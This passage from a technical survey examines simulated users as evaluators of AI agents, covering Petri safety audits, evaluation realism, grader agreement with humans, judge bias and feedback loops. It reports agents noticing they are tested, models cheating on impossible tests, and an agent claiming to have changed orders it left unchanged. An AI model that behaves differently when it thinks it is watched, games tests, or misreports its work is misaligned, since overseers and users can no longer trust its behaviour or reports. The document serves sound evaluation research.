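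When a simulator running on GPT-5.6 Terra replayed the session, it told the agent that `is_animated` was a property and that the calls to it in `presenter.py` needed fixing. Ten messages later, it listed, in order, the function calls for hiding the window. The simulator could write these messages because it receives the text of the files and summaries of tool errors at every turn. A person who never opens those files couldn't have written either one.

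Across 351 replayed sessions, Terra's messages were 3.46 times as likely to contain code as the real users' messages. When other real users in the collection passed on technical information, they typically pasted an error message and asked the agent to fix it.

An agent with this sort of help doesn't have to find the bug, so the replay no longer tests whether it can. However, the ratio shouldn't be applied to all coding agents. Many people in these sessions wanted an app or a game and had no interest in the code, whereas professional developers routinely name functions and files. A simulated developer who writes too little code could be just as unrealistic.

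A simulated user still needs the files to check the agent's claims, as SWE-INTERACT's simulated user does, but it could describe any problem only in terms the real user would know.

### Agents that recognise a simulated user

The differences described so far affect the agent whether or not it notices them. A capable agent may also realise that its user is simulated and behave differently. The test would then measure how the agent acts when it knows it is being tested.

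Most of the evidence comes from safety testing with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, a language model called the auditor plays the user and invents the agent's instructions and the results of its tools. Testers use it to see whether the agent will deceive someone, help with a crime or take drastic action on its own. Agents sometimes write in their reasoning that the situation looks like a test.

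Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that an agent is being tested: those that belong to the scenario, such as an unusual amount of power for the agent, and those that the tester could avoid, such as implausible behaviour by the user. Anthropic therefore added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions before the agent sees it and sends unrealistic ones back for rewriting. It also revised the scenarios by hand. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being tested 47.3% less often (median across models). The classifier alone reduced these mentions by 37.2%.

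The agents' behaviour changed much less, and most models misbehaved at broadly similar rates before and after the scenarios were made more realistic. Several took drastic action on their own less often, although an agent that had been behaving well because it suspected a test would be expected to do so more often. Anthropic found an explanation in the transcripts. The temptations were so well hidden in the more realistic scenarios that some agents missed them.

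An agent may notice things that it doesn't mention in its reasoning. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) therefore gave a judge pairs of sessions, one from Petri and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The judge mistook the Petri session for the real one in only 4.6% of comparisons at first, and in 32.8% when the auditor could use genuine system prompts, tool definitions and code. If the sessions were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%.

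In these sessions, the agent had instructions to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The more realistic sessions didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in them, but the error bars were wide. Kissane and colleagues caution that an agent might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in, and 32.8% is still well below near-certainty.

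Models can also mistake real conversations for tests. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did so confidently with coding sessions, and it was especially likely to do so when a conversation contained harmful requests. An agent that behaves well whenever a conversation looks odd would therefore also behave well with some real users.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the user, because the auditor invents the agent's entire environment. The largest improvement came from making the prompts, tools and code more realistic, while better wording in the user's messages seems to help less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* identifies the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations as the main obstacles. Unnatural conversations are also a problem with ordinary simulated users, since a customer who never gets impatient is unrealistic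 however well each message is written.

Recent models can spot a simulated user when asked, as GPT-6 Luna did with SWE-Together's simulator. But GPT-6 Luna could compare the simulated session with a real one, which an agent in the middle of a task can't do. The Petri experiments measured misbehaviour, so they can't show whether an agent that recognises a simulated customer asks fewer questions, checks its work less carefully or tries harder to please.

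## Whether simulated users grade agents as real users do

Simulated users' grades need their own comparison with people. There are several kinds of grade, and they can disagree completely about a single session.

In one τ²-bench task, the customer Yusuf Rossi asks how many t-shirt options the shop has and wants all his pending t-shirt orders changed to purple, size S, v-neck and polyester. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a session in which the agent lists the options and then reports that it has completed both changes. The simulated customer is satisfied and ends the session. Two language models, one playing an ordinary shopper and the other the shop's supervisor, each give the agent 7 out of 7. Three people who read the conversation give it 5.5. The binary reward is zero because the agent left one of the orders unchanged.

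### Four kinds of grade

| Grade | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | Final database or test results, sometimes also facts in the agent's messages | Rudeness, wasted effort, partial success, good results that the task's author didn't expect |
| Rating by the simulated user | The conversation, the user's private goal, and any files the user can see | The shop's records and policy, and anything else hidden from the user |
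| Rating by a separate LLM judge | Whatever the evaluator supplies, from the visible messages to every tool call | Faults outside that evidence, and faults it overlooks |
| Count of the user's reactions | Approvals, corrections and complaints during the session | Faults the user never mentions |

A binary reward is easy to compute and repeatable, but it gives no credit for partial success. In Yusuf's session, 12 of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, yet the agent received the same score as one that did nothing. The supervisor judge missed the unchanged order even though it had access to the tool calls and Yusuf's goal.

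Counting reactions avoids asking anyone for a rating. User Correction, from SWE-Together, is one such count. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues use a broader one, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's messages after the opening as *accept*, *extend*, *correct*, *redirect* or *reject*, and also records when the user stops. The total for a session is

$$s = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}.$$

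Requests for more work and changes of direction count as zero. An agent's score is its total over all sessions, divided by the number of labelled reactions and stops. If a user accepts twice, extends the task once, makes three corrections and then stops, the session contributes 2 + 0 − 3 + 1 = 0 to the total.

The same count works for real sessions, which is a big advantage because few real users fill in surveys. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, note that explicit feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users. But the formula adds a point when the user stops, whether they are happy or have given up. It also depends entirely on the user objecting when something is wrong.

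### "Perfect" for two different results

One real user in Hengguang Zhou and colleagues' collection wanted a name, a logo, a description and a banner for a new YouTube channel. The researchers replayed the session with two agents and the same simulated user. The image generator failed for both agents.

The first agent drew the logo and banner in code and delivered two suitably sized image files. The second wrote prompts for the user to paste into a free image generator and left the workspace empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect". It asked the second agent for full details it could use directly, so it may have noticed that something was missing, but it never objected to the missing files. A count of approvals and corrections would therefore barely distinguish an agent that did the job from one that told the user how to do it.

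In another replay, the simulator's profile included the real user's repeated request for a payment card in 8K resolution. The simulated user pointed out that the image was only 1920 × 1080, but approved it after deciding that this was enough for WhatsApp. Better access to the files might have fixed the first case, but it wouldn't have helped here.

These are individual examples that the researchers picked to illustrate failures. To measure how well simulated grades match human grades in general, evaluators need many sessions that real users have rated.

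### SimulatorArena's 909 rated conversations

Dou and colleagues collected such ratings for SimulatorArena. They recruited 107 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to work with nine assistants from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Phi-3 models. The participants held 450 conversations about maths problems and 459 about writing an email, a blog post or a creative piece. They chose problems or topics that interested them. Writers first answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say, so that they came with their own ideas, as people usually do. Afterwards, everyone rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Writers also rated the finished document, and maths students submitted an answer.

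The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user. A separate GPT-4o judge read the simulated conversation and rated the assistant on the same scale. The results therefore reflect the combined performance of the simulator and the judge.

The plain simulator knew the task and reasoned before each message, but it had no description of the person it was replacing. The better versions had a *user profile*, which GPT-4o extracted from the real conversation in two parts:

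- *Knowledge.* For maths, GPT-4o listed the concepts needed for the solution and sorted each into one of four levels, from "knows well" to "not introduced". For writing, it extracted preferences such as tone, formality and how to sign off an email.
- *Message style.* The researchers started with 21 general traits, such as spelling and how often the user asks for explanations. GPT-4o then compared ten real conversations with simulated versions and suggested further traits that told them apart. The final lists had 29 traits for maths and 28 for writing.

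Some versions also specified a range for message length. For example, if a person's messages had 3 to 43 words, the simulator's range was 1 to 45 words.

The best profile for tutoring described only how the student interacts, such as how thoroughly they answer and how they react to corrections. For writing, the full profile worked best. These are the Spearman rank correlations between the simulated ratings and the human ones:

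| Ratings compared | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, profile | Writing, plain | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 9 assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the middle row. Each group contains one assistant's conversations at one of three difficulty levels, or about one of three kinds of document. The simulators with profiles cost 9 or 10 cents per conversation, compared with $5.33 for a person in tutoring and $6.50 in writing. The most expensive variant cost less than 3% as much as a person.

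### Why groups agree better than single conversations

Averaging removes noise, so the correlation rises even if the simulator is no better at predicting any one person's rating. Suppose that the real differences between groups have a variance of 1, and that each human or simulated rating adds independent noise with a variance of 2.25. The correlation for single conversations is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.25} \approx 0.31.$$

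Averaging 16 conversations divides the noise variance by 16, so the correlation between group averages is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.25/16} \approx 0.88.$$

SimulatorArena's groups contain about 16 conversations on average, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.77 is unsurprising. The 0.77 correlation supports claims about groups of conversations, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict whether a particular student was happy.

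People would also find that hard to predict. Among pairs of participants who worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, 85.3% gave different ratings, and 55.9% differed by more than one point. Pairs of writers disagreed somewhat less often about both the interaction and the finished document. A simulated rating that didn't match one student's might have matched another's.

The groups also mix differences in problem difficulty with differences between assistants. If people and the simulator both give lower ratings on harder problems, the correlation rises, but this doesn't help anyone choose an assistant. The last row of the table is closer to what an evaluator needs, and there is no evidence there that profiles help to rank assistants. The correlation in that row was 0.97 without a profile and 0.88 with one, although nine assistants are too few to draw a firm conclusion from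 the difference.

The figures for writing assistants are probably low because people rated most of the assistants about equally. Seven of the nine had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so the order of those seven was probably mostly noise, which no simulator could be expected to reproduce.

Profiles may help partly because they shorten the simulator's messages. On writing tasks, people averaged 33 words per message and the plain simulator averaged 124. Adding only the length range cut the simulator's average to 31 words and raised the correlation over the 27 groups from 0.55 to 0.71, as high as with the full profile. In tutoring, the length range alone gave 0.66, so the description of how the student interacts seems to add something there. Dou and colleagues also picked the best of eight profile versions on the same conversations they used to report its score, which makes the result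 look slightly better than it would on new data.

Replacing real users with simulated ones reduced agreement a little for tutoring and considerably more for writing. When the GPT-4o judge rated the original conversations with people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing over the 27 groups. With simulated users, the highest correlations were 0.77 for tutoring and 0.74 for writing. The writing figure comes from a simulator running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did slightly better than GPT-4o with the same kind of profile (0.70). The larger drop for writing makes sense because the simulator has to reconstruct a writer's ideas and preferences, while a maths problem largely determines what a student will need.

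Simulated students poorly reproduced how a session ended. The researchers checked whether the simulated student reached the right answer when the person had. The macro F1 score, which weighs right and wrong answers equally, was 0.67. A perfect match would score 1 and random guessing about 0.5.

### The survey in the 451-person study

SimulatorArena covers tutoring and writing, but not agents that change records on the user's behalf. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues directly compared how people and language models rate such agents. Their participants played a τ-bench customer and then filled in a survey about the agent. Language models answered the same questions about the same interactions. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was near the average for the models they tested.

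GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did. The question had only three answers (no, partially and yes), so the largest possible difference was 2 points. GPT-5.1 also rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher, on a question with five answers, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points.

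Unsurprisingly, a language model rates another model's writing as natural. People may also have found the agent more robotic because the interface displayed its intermediate steps, and some participants found the responses wordy. The difference on task completion is small enough that "stricter" may overstate it. The variation in bias between questions is more useful to know, because it means an evaluator can't correct a simulated survey by subtracting the same amount from every answer.

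### When the customer and the database disagree

The participants disagreed with the binary reward even more than with GPT-5.1. They judged 70.6% of the zero-reward sessions successful, but at most 67% of the full-reward sessions, because they rated 33% of those unsuccessful or only partly successful. The association between their judgments and the reward was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and other qualities were nearly the same whatever the reward.

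Xuhui Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward is largely unrelated to the quality people perceive. That is a fair description of the data, but it leaves open who was right about whether the agent had done its job. There are several ways for a customer to be happy with a session that gets zero reward:

- The agent did something the shop's policy forbids, such as granting a refund. The customer got what they wanted and has no reason to complain, but the shop does.
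- The agent claimed to have made a change and hadn't, as with Yusuf's t-shirts. The customer can't see the order database and believes it.
- The participant misread the instructions and asked for the wrong item. The agent did exactly what they asked, so the database doesn't match the expected one.
- The expected database is wrong. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that later audits found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards.

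The reward is right in the first two cases, and the customer's judgment is more defensible in the other two. The study doesn't report how common each case is. But Seshadri and colleagues blamed the person for most of the failed human sessions they read, so the third case could be common. If it is, many of the zero rewards in human sessions are unfair to the agent.

Some of the disagreement in the other direction is only about what counts as completing the task. The survey let participants answer that the agent hadn't completed the task because of a policy issue, which it had clearly explained. The agent received full reward in 81% of the sessions where they chose this answer. For example, an agent that correctly refuses a refund can receive full reward even though the customer didn't get what they asked for. To the extent that the 33% includes such sessions, the participants' answers are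 consistent with the reward.

People with more training and more information also make mistakes. Luo and Gao report on agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses at Meta, where expert reviewers audit a sample of the labels. Ordinary reviewers working alone were right about task completion in 67.9% of conversations for one agent and 75.0% for another. The LLM judge alone was right in 75.6% and 75.0%. A combined process, in which the judge and a reviewer labelled each conversation independently and a stronger reviewer settled disagreements after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning, was right in 82.1% and 81.7%. The figures come from one company and have no confidence intervals, but they don't support treating human judgement as correct by default.

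An evaluation should use customers' own answers to measure their experience. To determine whether the agent obeyed the policy and changed the right records, it should check the database, provided someone has confirmed that the task and its expected result are correct.

### Satisfied with a failed task

Bodhwani and colleagues studied this gap in the case where companies test agents on simulated customers and promote the one that an LLM judge scores highest. They ran 25 agent configurations from six providers on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, for about 3,700 sessions. Two kinds of judge scored each session from 1 to 7. The *supervisor* judge saw everything, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and put policy and task completion first. The *shopper* judge saw only the visible messages and rated how the conversation felt.

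Three people also rated 150 sessions from a separate experiment, in which one agent ran under 12 settings, four of them deliberately crippling. The table gives the failure rate among sessions that each grader scored 5 or higher, next to the failure rate for all the sessions in that pool:

| Grader | Failed, among sessions rated 5 or higher | Failed, all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Three human readers | 57.5% | 57.3% |
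| Shopper judge | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Supervisor judge | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The 57.5% failure rate among sessions that humans rated highly was about the same as the rate in the whole sample, so a high human rating didn't lower the chance of failure. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 40 sessions, 23 of which failed, and the true rate could plausibly lie between about 42% and 72%. Over all 150 sessions, though, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, which makes a strong positive relationship very unlikely.

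However, these readers weren't the customers. They saw only the visible conversation, and their instructions were to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics. One of the crippled agents had to stop after six steps and failed every task, yet the readers rated it higher on average than the standard version (4.64 against 4.15), presumably because the conversation ended while it was still going well. A real customer whose chat broke off halfway would have been much less pleased. So the experiment shows that a pleasant conversation is poor evidence of success, but it doesn't measure how satisfied a failing agent's customers would be.

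The tutoring data from SimulatorArena avoid this problem because the raters took part in the conversations themselves. In Bodhwani and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 31 conversations rated 8 or higher (38.7%) ended with a wrong answer. In SimulatorArena as a whole, about 34% of students got the answer wrong, so a high rating did not indicate a correct solution here either. Students who need a tutor are poorly equipped to catch the tutor's mistakes. In one conversation, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times, and the student has to count the passes. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, which implies 330 in total, but then congratulated the student on the answer 165. The student gave the tutor 10 out of 10.

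The supervisor judge gave that conversation 1 out of 7, and its approval halved the failure rate in the customer-service sessions. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the supervisor's advantage over the shopper to the evidence it could see. They are probably right, but the two also had different instructions, and nobody tested the shopper's instructions with the supervisor's evidence.

Satisfaction also depends on which user the simulator plays. Agents succeeded in 38% of sessions with anxious customers and 38% of sessions with sceptical customers who haggled, but the shopper judge's ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. If a team changed the mix of simulated customers between two tests, the average rating could therefore rise or fall even if the agent stayed the same.

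### Choosing between similar agents

The supervisor judge ranked the 25 configurations in nearly the same order as binary reward did. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94. When two configurations' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one in only 0.9% of pairs.

For pairs closer than that, it preferred the worse agent in 31% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is a serious limitation, because developers usually compare a new version with a slightly older one. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% runs from 11.6% to 50%. The success rates are also estimates, with standard errors of about 3 or 4 points for most configurations, so the "worse" agent in some of these pairs may be the better one.

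Adding more judges didn't help. The average score from four judges was higher for the lower-reward agent in 27 of 87 close pairs, the same share as with one judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Refusing to rank pairs whose scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8%, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

The correlation of 0.94 is between two grades of the same simulated sessions. It was 0.93 when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one simulator. Neither figure includes sessions with people, so they can't show that real customers would rank the agents in the same order. The comparison between SWE-WhatIf and Agent Arena used real users' reactions, but it covered only five models.

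### Do judges favour their own family?

If a judge prefers text from models like itself, one company's agents gain an unfair advantage. A simple comparison of scores can't detect this, because those agents may really be better. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore compared two judges, Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 was the harsher judge overall, so they calculated how much the gap between the judges widened for Claude agents:

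$$(\text{Opus} - \text{GPT})_{\text{Claude agents}} - (\text{Opus} - \text{GPT})_{\text{other agents}} = 0.75 \text{ points}.$$

A second pair of judges, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, gave 0.67 points. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to self-preference by the Claude judges. But the result would be the same if GPT-5.5 were unfairly harsh to Claude agents, and the paper's rankings at least partly support this explanation. The two best configurations by binary reward were both versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 ranked them fourth and sixth, behind three OpenAI configurations, and GPT-5.5 ranked them eighth and ninth. Both judges therefore ranked the best Claude agents lower than their reward warranted, and GPT-5.5 ranked them lower than Opus 4.8 did.

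Dou and colleagues found no self-preference among the five models they tried as judges. GPT-4o gave its own assistant the highest tutoring rating, but three of the other judges and the human raters also rated that assistant highest. The evidence for a family effect is therefore mixed, and the direction of any effect is uncertain. A difference of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale is still large enough to change whether an agent passes a fixed threshold, so it is sensible to get a second opinion from a different company's model.

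### Rankings are more reliable than scores

A judge can be wrong quite often and still rank agents correctly. Luo and Gao give a formula that explains why. Let $p$ be the share of sessions with a real fault, TPR the share of faulty sessions that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good sessions that it flags by mistake. On average, the judge reports a fault in

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

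of sessions. The difference TPR − FPR is the *net detection rate*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information.

As an invented example, take a judge with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%. Agent A has faults in 20% of its sessions and agent B in 30%. The judge reports

- Agent A: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 30%
- Agent B: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 35%

Both figures are too high and the gap has halved, but A still ranks above B. The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both agents. Suppose B writes in a style the judge favors, so that for B the TPR falls to 60% and the FPR to 10%. The judge's figure for B is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 25%, which puts B above A.

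SimulatorArena's tutoring ratings show a similar pattern. These are the interaction ratings of six assistants, first from people and then from the best simulator and judge. The two sets of problems were similar but not identical:

| Assistant | People | Simulator and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 |
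| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 |

Simulated users ranked the six assistants in the same order as real users did, but rated five of them higher, by up to a full point. The gap between the first and third also shrank, from 0.64 to 0.10. When Dou and colleagues used the simulator to test 18 assistants on writing, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10. A difference of a few hundredths of a point in that range isn't a reason to prefer one assistant over another.

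Simulated grades can therefore support the claim that one agent is clearly better than another at tasks like those tested, if the gap is large and the judge can see what the agent did. They don't support the claim that customers would give an agent 8.6 out of 10 or be satisfied in 90% of sessions. Simulated success rates also depend on which model plays the customer, so they aren't absolute measures. When Bodhwani and colleagues changed only that model, the average success rate over the 12 versions of their test agent fell from 32% to 21%.

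An evaluator who needs an absolute figure can estimate the judge's two error rates on a sample with carefully checked labels and solve the formula for $p$. For agent A, this gives (0.30 − 0.20)/0.5 = 20%, the correct value. But the correction divides by the net detection rate, so the result is very noisy if the judge is weak and meaningless if it does no better than chance. Meta had used a panel of LLM judges for over a year before anyone measured its net detection rate on faults in the agent's own abilities. The rate was −0.022, no better than chance, and rose to 0.55 over later audits as the team revised the judges, the guidelines and the human labels together.

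## What repeated rounds of simulated feedback do to an agent

A biased grade does the most harm when an agent learns from it. Within a session, the agent can use each comment from the simulated user to fix its work. Between sessions, developers can use the comments and grades to change the agent, so the simulator's habits start to affect how the agent behaves. Scores usually rise in both cases, but part of the increase may come from the simulator's help or from the agent adapting to that one simulator.

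### What each feedback round adds

To put a number on feedback within a session, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MINT*, gave language models 586 problems in reasoning, coding and a text-based household simulation. Each model had five turns and two chances to propose a solution. In one version of the test, the simulated user said only whether a proposed answer was wrong. In the other, GPT-4 played a patient teacher who commented after every turn. The gain from feedback is the difference between the two success rates:

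$$\Delta_{\text{feedback}} = SR_5^{\text{with comments}} - SR_5^{\text{without}}.$$

The 20 models gained between about 2 and 17 percentage points. GPT-4, commenting on its own work, gained nothing. Wang and colleagues then varied the feedback for one model, GPT-3.5, which solved 35.9% of the problems without comments:

| Feedback | Reasoning | Household tasks | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
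| Comment after every turn | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| Comment only on proposed solutions | +5.3 | +4.5 | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| "Good" or "bad" after every turn | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| Comment after every turn from a teacher who has the solution | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the content of the comments, since a verdict alone after every turn adds less than 3 points. Giving the teacher the solution nearly doubles the gain in coding but turns a large gain in household tasks into a loss. Wang and colleagues suspect that the solution confuses the teacher in household tasks, because it is one particular sequence of actions and the model has often already done something else.

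The gain also depends on which model gives the feedback. GPT-3.5 solved 51% of the problems with GPT-4 as the teacher but 22% with Llama-2-70B-chat, far fewer than with no teacher. A model that solved more problems wasn't necessarily a better teacher. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct was the worst solver of the seven teachers and still helped a little, while a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context solved more problems than its pupil but lowered the pupil's score by 10 points. An evaluator therefore can't attribute the gain per round to the agent alone.

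In a small comparison, one round of human comments and one round of GPT-4 comments led to similar success rates (32.7% and 33.6%). But the people were annotators whose job was to write helpful comments on someone else's problem. An ordinary user who wants the problem solved may give much less helpful feedback.

### When the simulated user knows the answer

*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems and separated the feedback by kind. The feedback could include compiler messages, test results, or comments from GPT-4o playing a user. A "novice" user mostly restated the error messages. An "expert" user compared the model's code with a correct solution and explained what to change.

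The raw success rates are hard to compare because the models start from different levels. It helps to ask what share of the problems a model failed at first it then managed to repair:

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{S_{\text{with feedback}} - S_{\text{alone}}}{100 - S_{\text{alone}}}.$$

The last two columns apply this formula to the success rates that Han and colleagues report:

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with all test results | Solved with the expert | Repaired with tests | Repaired with the expert |
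|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.8% | 23.0% | 61.7% | 2% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 35.2% | 37.5% | 82.8% | 4% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.4% | 64.8% | 86.7% | 36% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 70.5% | 89.7% | 45% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 34% | 64% |

CodeLlama-7B can do almost nothing with a failed test, because it would have to work out the cause itself. With the expert's feedback, it repairs half of its failures and solves far more problems than GPT-4o does alone. Han and colleagues correctly present this as a weak model overtaking a strong one with the help of feedback. However, the feedback came from GPT-4o with access to the correct solution, so the score of 61.7% largely measures GPT-4o's help.

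The expert's feedback also hides differences between models. GPT-4o's repair rate is about 20 times CodeLlama's with test results but only a quarter higher with the expert's feedback, which also lets the small DeepSeek model overtake GPT-4o on problems solved.

Han and colleagues checked that the simulated expert didn't leak the solution's code, which rules out copying. But telling the model exactly which line is wrong and what that line should do can help as much as giving it the corrected line. The expert is also an odd user to simulate, since someone who already has working code has little reason to ask for it.

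Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) provide a useful control in *When Benchmarks Talk*. They cut long descriptions of coding problems to one-sentence summaries, so the model had to get the missing details from a simulated user that had the full problem and a correct solution. If the user only supplied those details, models should do about as well as when they receive the full problem at the start.

On two of the three sets of problems, models did better with a summary and simulated feedback than with the full problem. On APPS, averaged over ten models, the code passed 33.5% of the tests with the full problem and 42.8% with the summary plus comments on specific lines. With the summary and only the model's own criticism, it passed 3.4%. On ClassEval, the code passed 71.4% with the full problem and 75.9% with the summary and the same kind of comments. Pan and colleagues suggest that the simulated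 user supplied general programming guidance along with the missing details. The procedure also helped, because the model had five attempts instead of one and the session stopped as soon as the code was correct. A real user without a complete set of tests couldn't tell exactly when to stop.

### Feedback changes the order of models

Some models make much better use of feedback than others, so a ranking can change when a test becomes interactive. In MINT, Claude 2 solved 26.4% of the problems in a single turn, while the cheaper Claude Instant solved 12.1%. With five turns of tool use and no teacher, Claude Instant solved 45.9% and Claude 2 solved 39.9%.

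Pan and colleagues compared rankings of their ten models and found shifts of up to four places on LiveCodeBench, the third set. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how far each model moved and dividing by the largest possible total. For comments on specific lines, this distance was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on the set, or one to two places per model on average. The top models mostly stayed near the top. LiveCodeBench contributed only 70 problems, so models of similar ability would also swap places by chance.

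More recent agents show the same pattern. In SWE-INTERACT, Sonnet 4.6 ranked last of five agents when given the full specification but third when working with a simulated developer who nitpicks. Evaluators choosing an agent for interactive work therefore have good reason to test it interactively. The ranking may still apply to only one kind of user, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their simulator as an approximation of real users.

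Recorded feedback costs less than live feedback and can produce a similar ranking of models. Han and colleagues stored CodeLlama-7B's attempts with the simulated user's comments and asked other models to improve the stored code. The resulting rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 with those from live feedback. The comments still make sense because each new model receives the code they refer to, which avoids the main difficulty of replaying a recorded session. However, the test measures how well a model repairs CodeLlama's mistakes rather than its own.

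### The improvement loop

Between sessions, the agent itself changes. Most procedures for improving an agent with simulated users are versions of one loop. Let $A_0$ be the first version of the agent. Then, for each improvement round $k$:

1. *Collect.* Run agent $A_k$ with the simulated user on a set of training tasks and store the rollouts.
2. *Grade.* Score each rollout with a program, an LLM judge or the simulated user's own reactions.
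3. *Revise.* Change the prompt, the tools, the stored memory or the model's weights so that behaviour with high grades becomes more common. The result is $A_{k+1}$.
4. *Retest.* Run $A_{k+1}$ on other tasks, keep it if it scores higher than $A_k$, and start again.

Bias can enter at every step. During collection, the simulator determines which situations the agent encounters. If it never simulates impatience, the agent never practises with an impatient user. During grading, a judge may overlook certain faults or score certain styles too highly. Revision then reinforces whatever scored well because of these biases. If the retest uses the same simulator and judge, it repeats their biases and appears to confirm that the revision worked.

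Bias introduced when collecting conversations can look like a property of the agent. Fujita, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a test system for a Japanese app where fans chat with imitations of performers. They had two simulated fans talk to the same five chatbots, one running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other on a tiny model fine-tuned on the app's chat logs. The same judge graded both sets of conversations. One popular chatbot got 5 out of 5 for memory with the first fan and 2 with the second, whose messages often made no sense. The chatbot the researchers had expected to be weakest got full marks in every category with the second fan. Some of the difference is noise, since each pairing had only one conversation, but a developer who trusted those grades would have started fixing the wrong chatbots.

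A bias that adds the same amount to every version of the agent would be harmless in the loop. The trouble comes from biases that favour some changes over others. Suppose that a change has a real effect $g$ on the agent's success rate and that the simulator's preferences add $e$, so the developer measures $x = g + e$. If $g$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, the real part of a measured gain is on average

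$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, x,$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_e$ are the typical sizes of the two effects. If both are 2 points, half of every measured gain is real. Five rounds with a measured gain of 4 points each would add up to 20 points on the developer's chart and 10 with real users.

The real share of each measured gain also tends to fall over time, because developers usually find the big improvements first. If $\sigma_g$ drops to 1 point while $\sigma_e$ stays at 2, a fifth of each measured gain is real. Running more sessions doesn't help, because $e$ is a preference that the simulator shows every time. These numbers are invented, and $g$ and $e$ may well be related in practice, but a developer should trust a small gain in round ten less than a gain of the same size in round one.

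Han and colleagues found mild overspecialisation in coding. ReflectionCoder-33B is DeepSeek-Coder-33B with extra training in using test results and a novice's comments. It solved slightly more problems than the original when given that kind of feedback (57.2% against 56.6%), but fewer when given the expert's comments and no test results (81.4% against 85.4%).

### Storing feedback instead of retraining

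An agent can also learn by keeping a record of what users said. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 datasets that include legal, academic and creative tasks. They set aside a fifth of the tasks for testing. On the rest, a language model answered and a simulated user responded with criticism, a "like" or "dislike", or a click on the "copy" button. A memory system then stored these sessions and used them to answer the test tasks.

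The final score comes from each dataset's own scoring method, not from the simulated user's opinion. The system can therefore learn something useless from a misleading comment, but the comment can't directly raise the score.

Three purpose-built memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, did not consistently beat plain retrieval, which searches the stored sessions for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. On tasks with short instructions and long answers, such as writing a story, a model with no memory did better than all the memory systems. Ai and colleagues think the purpose-built systems treat feedback as facts to look up, when it is information about how to do a task.

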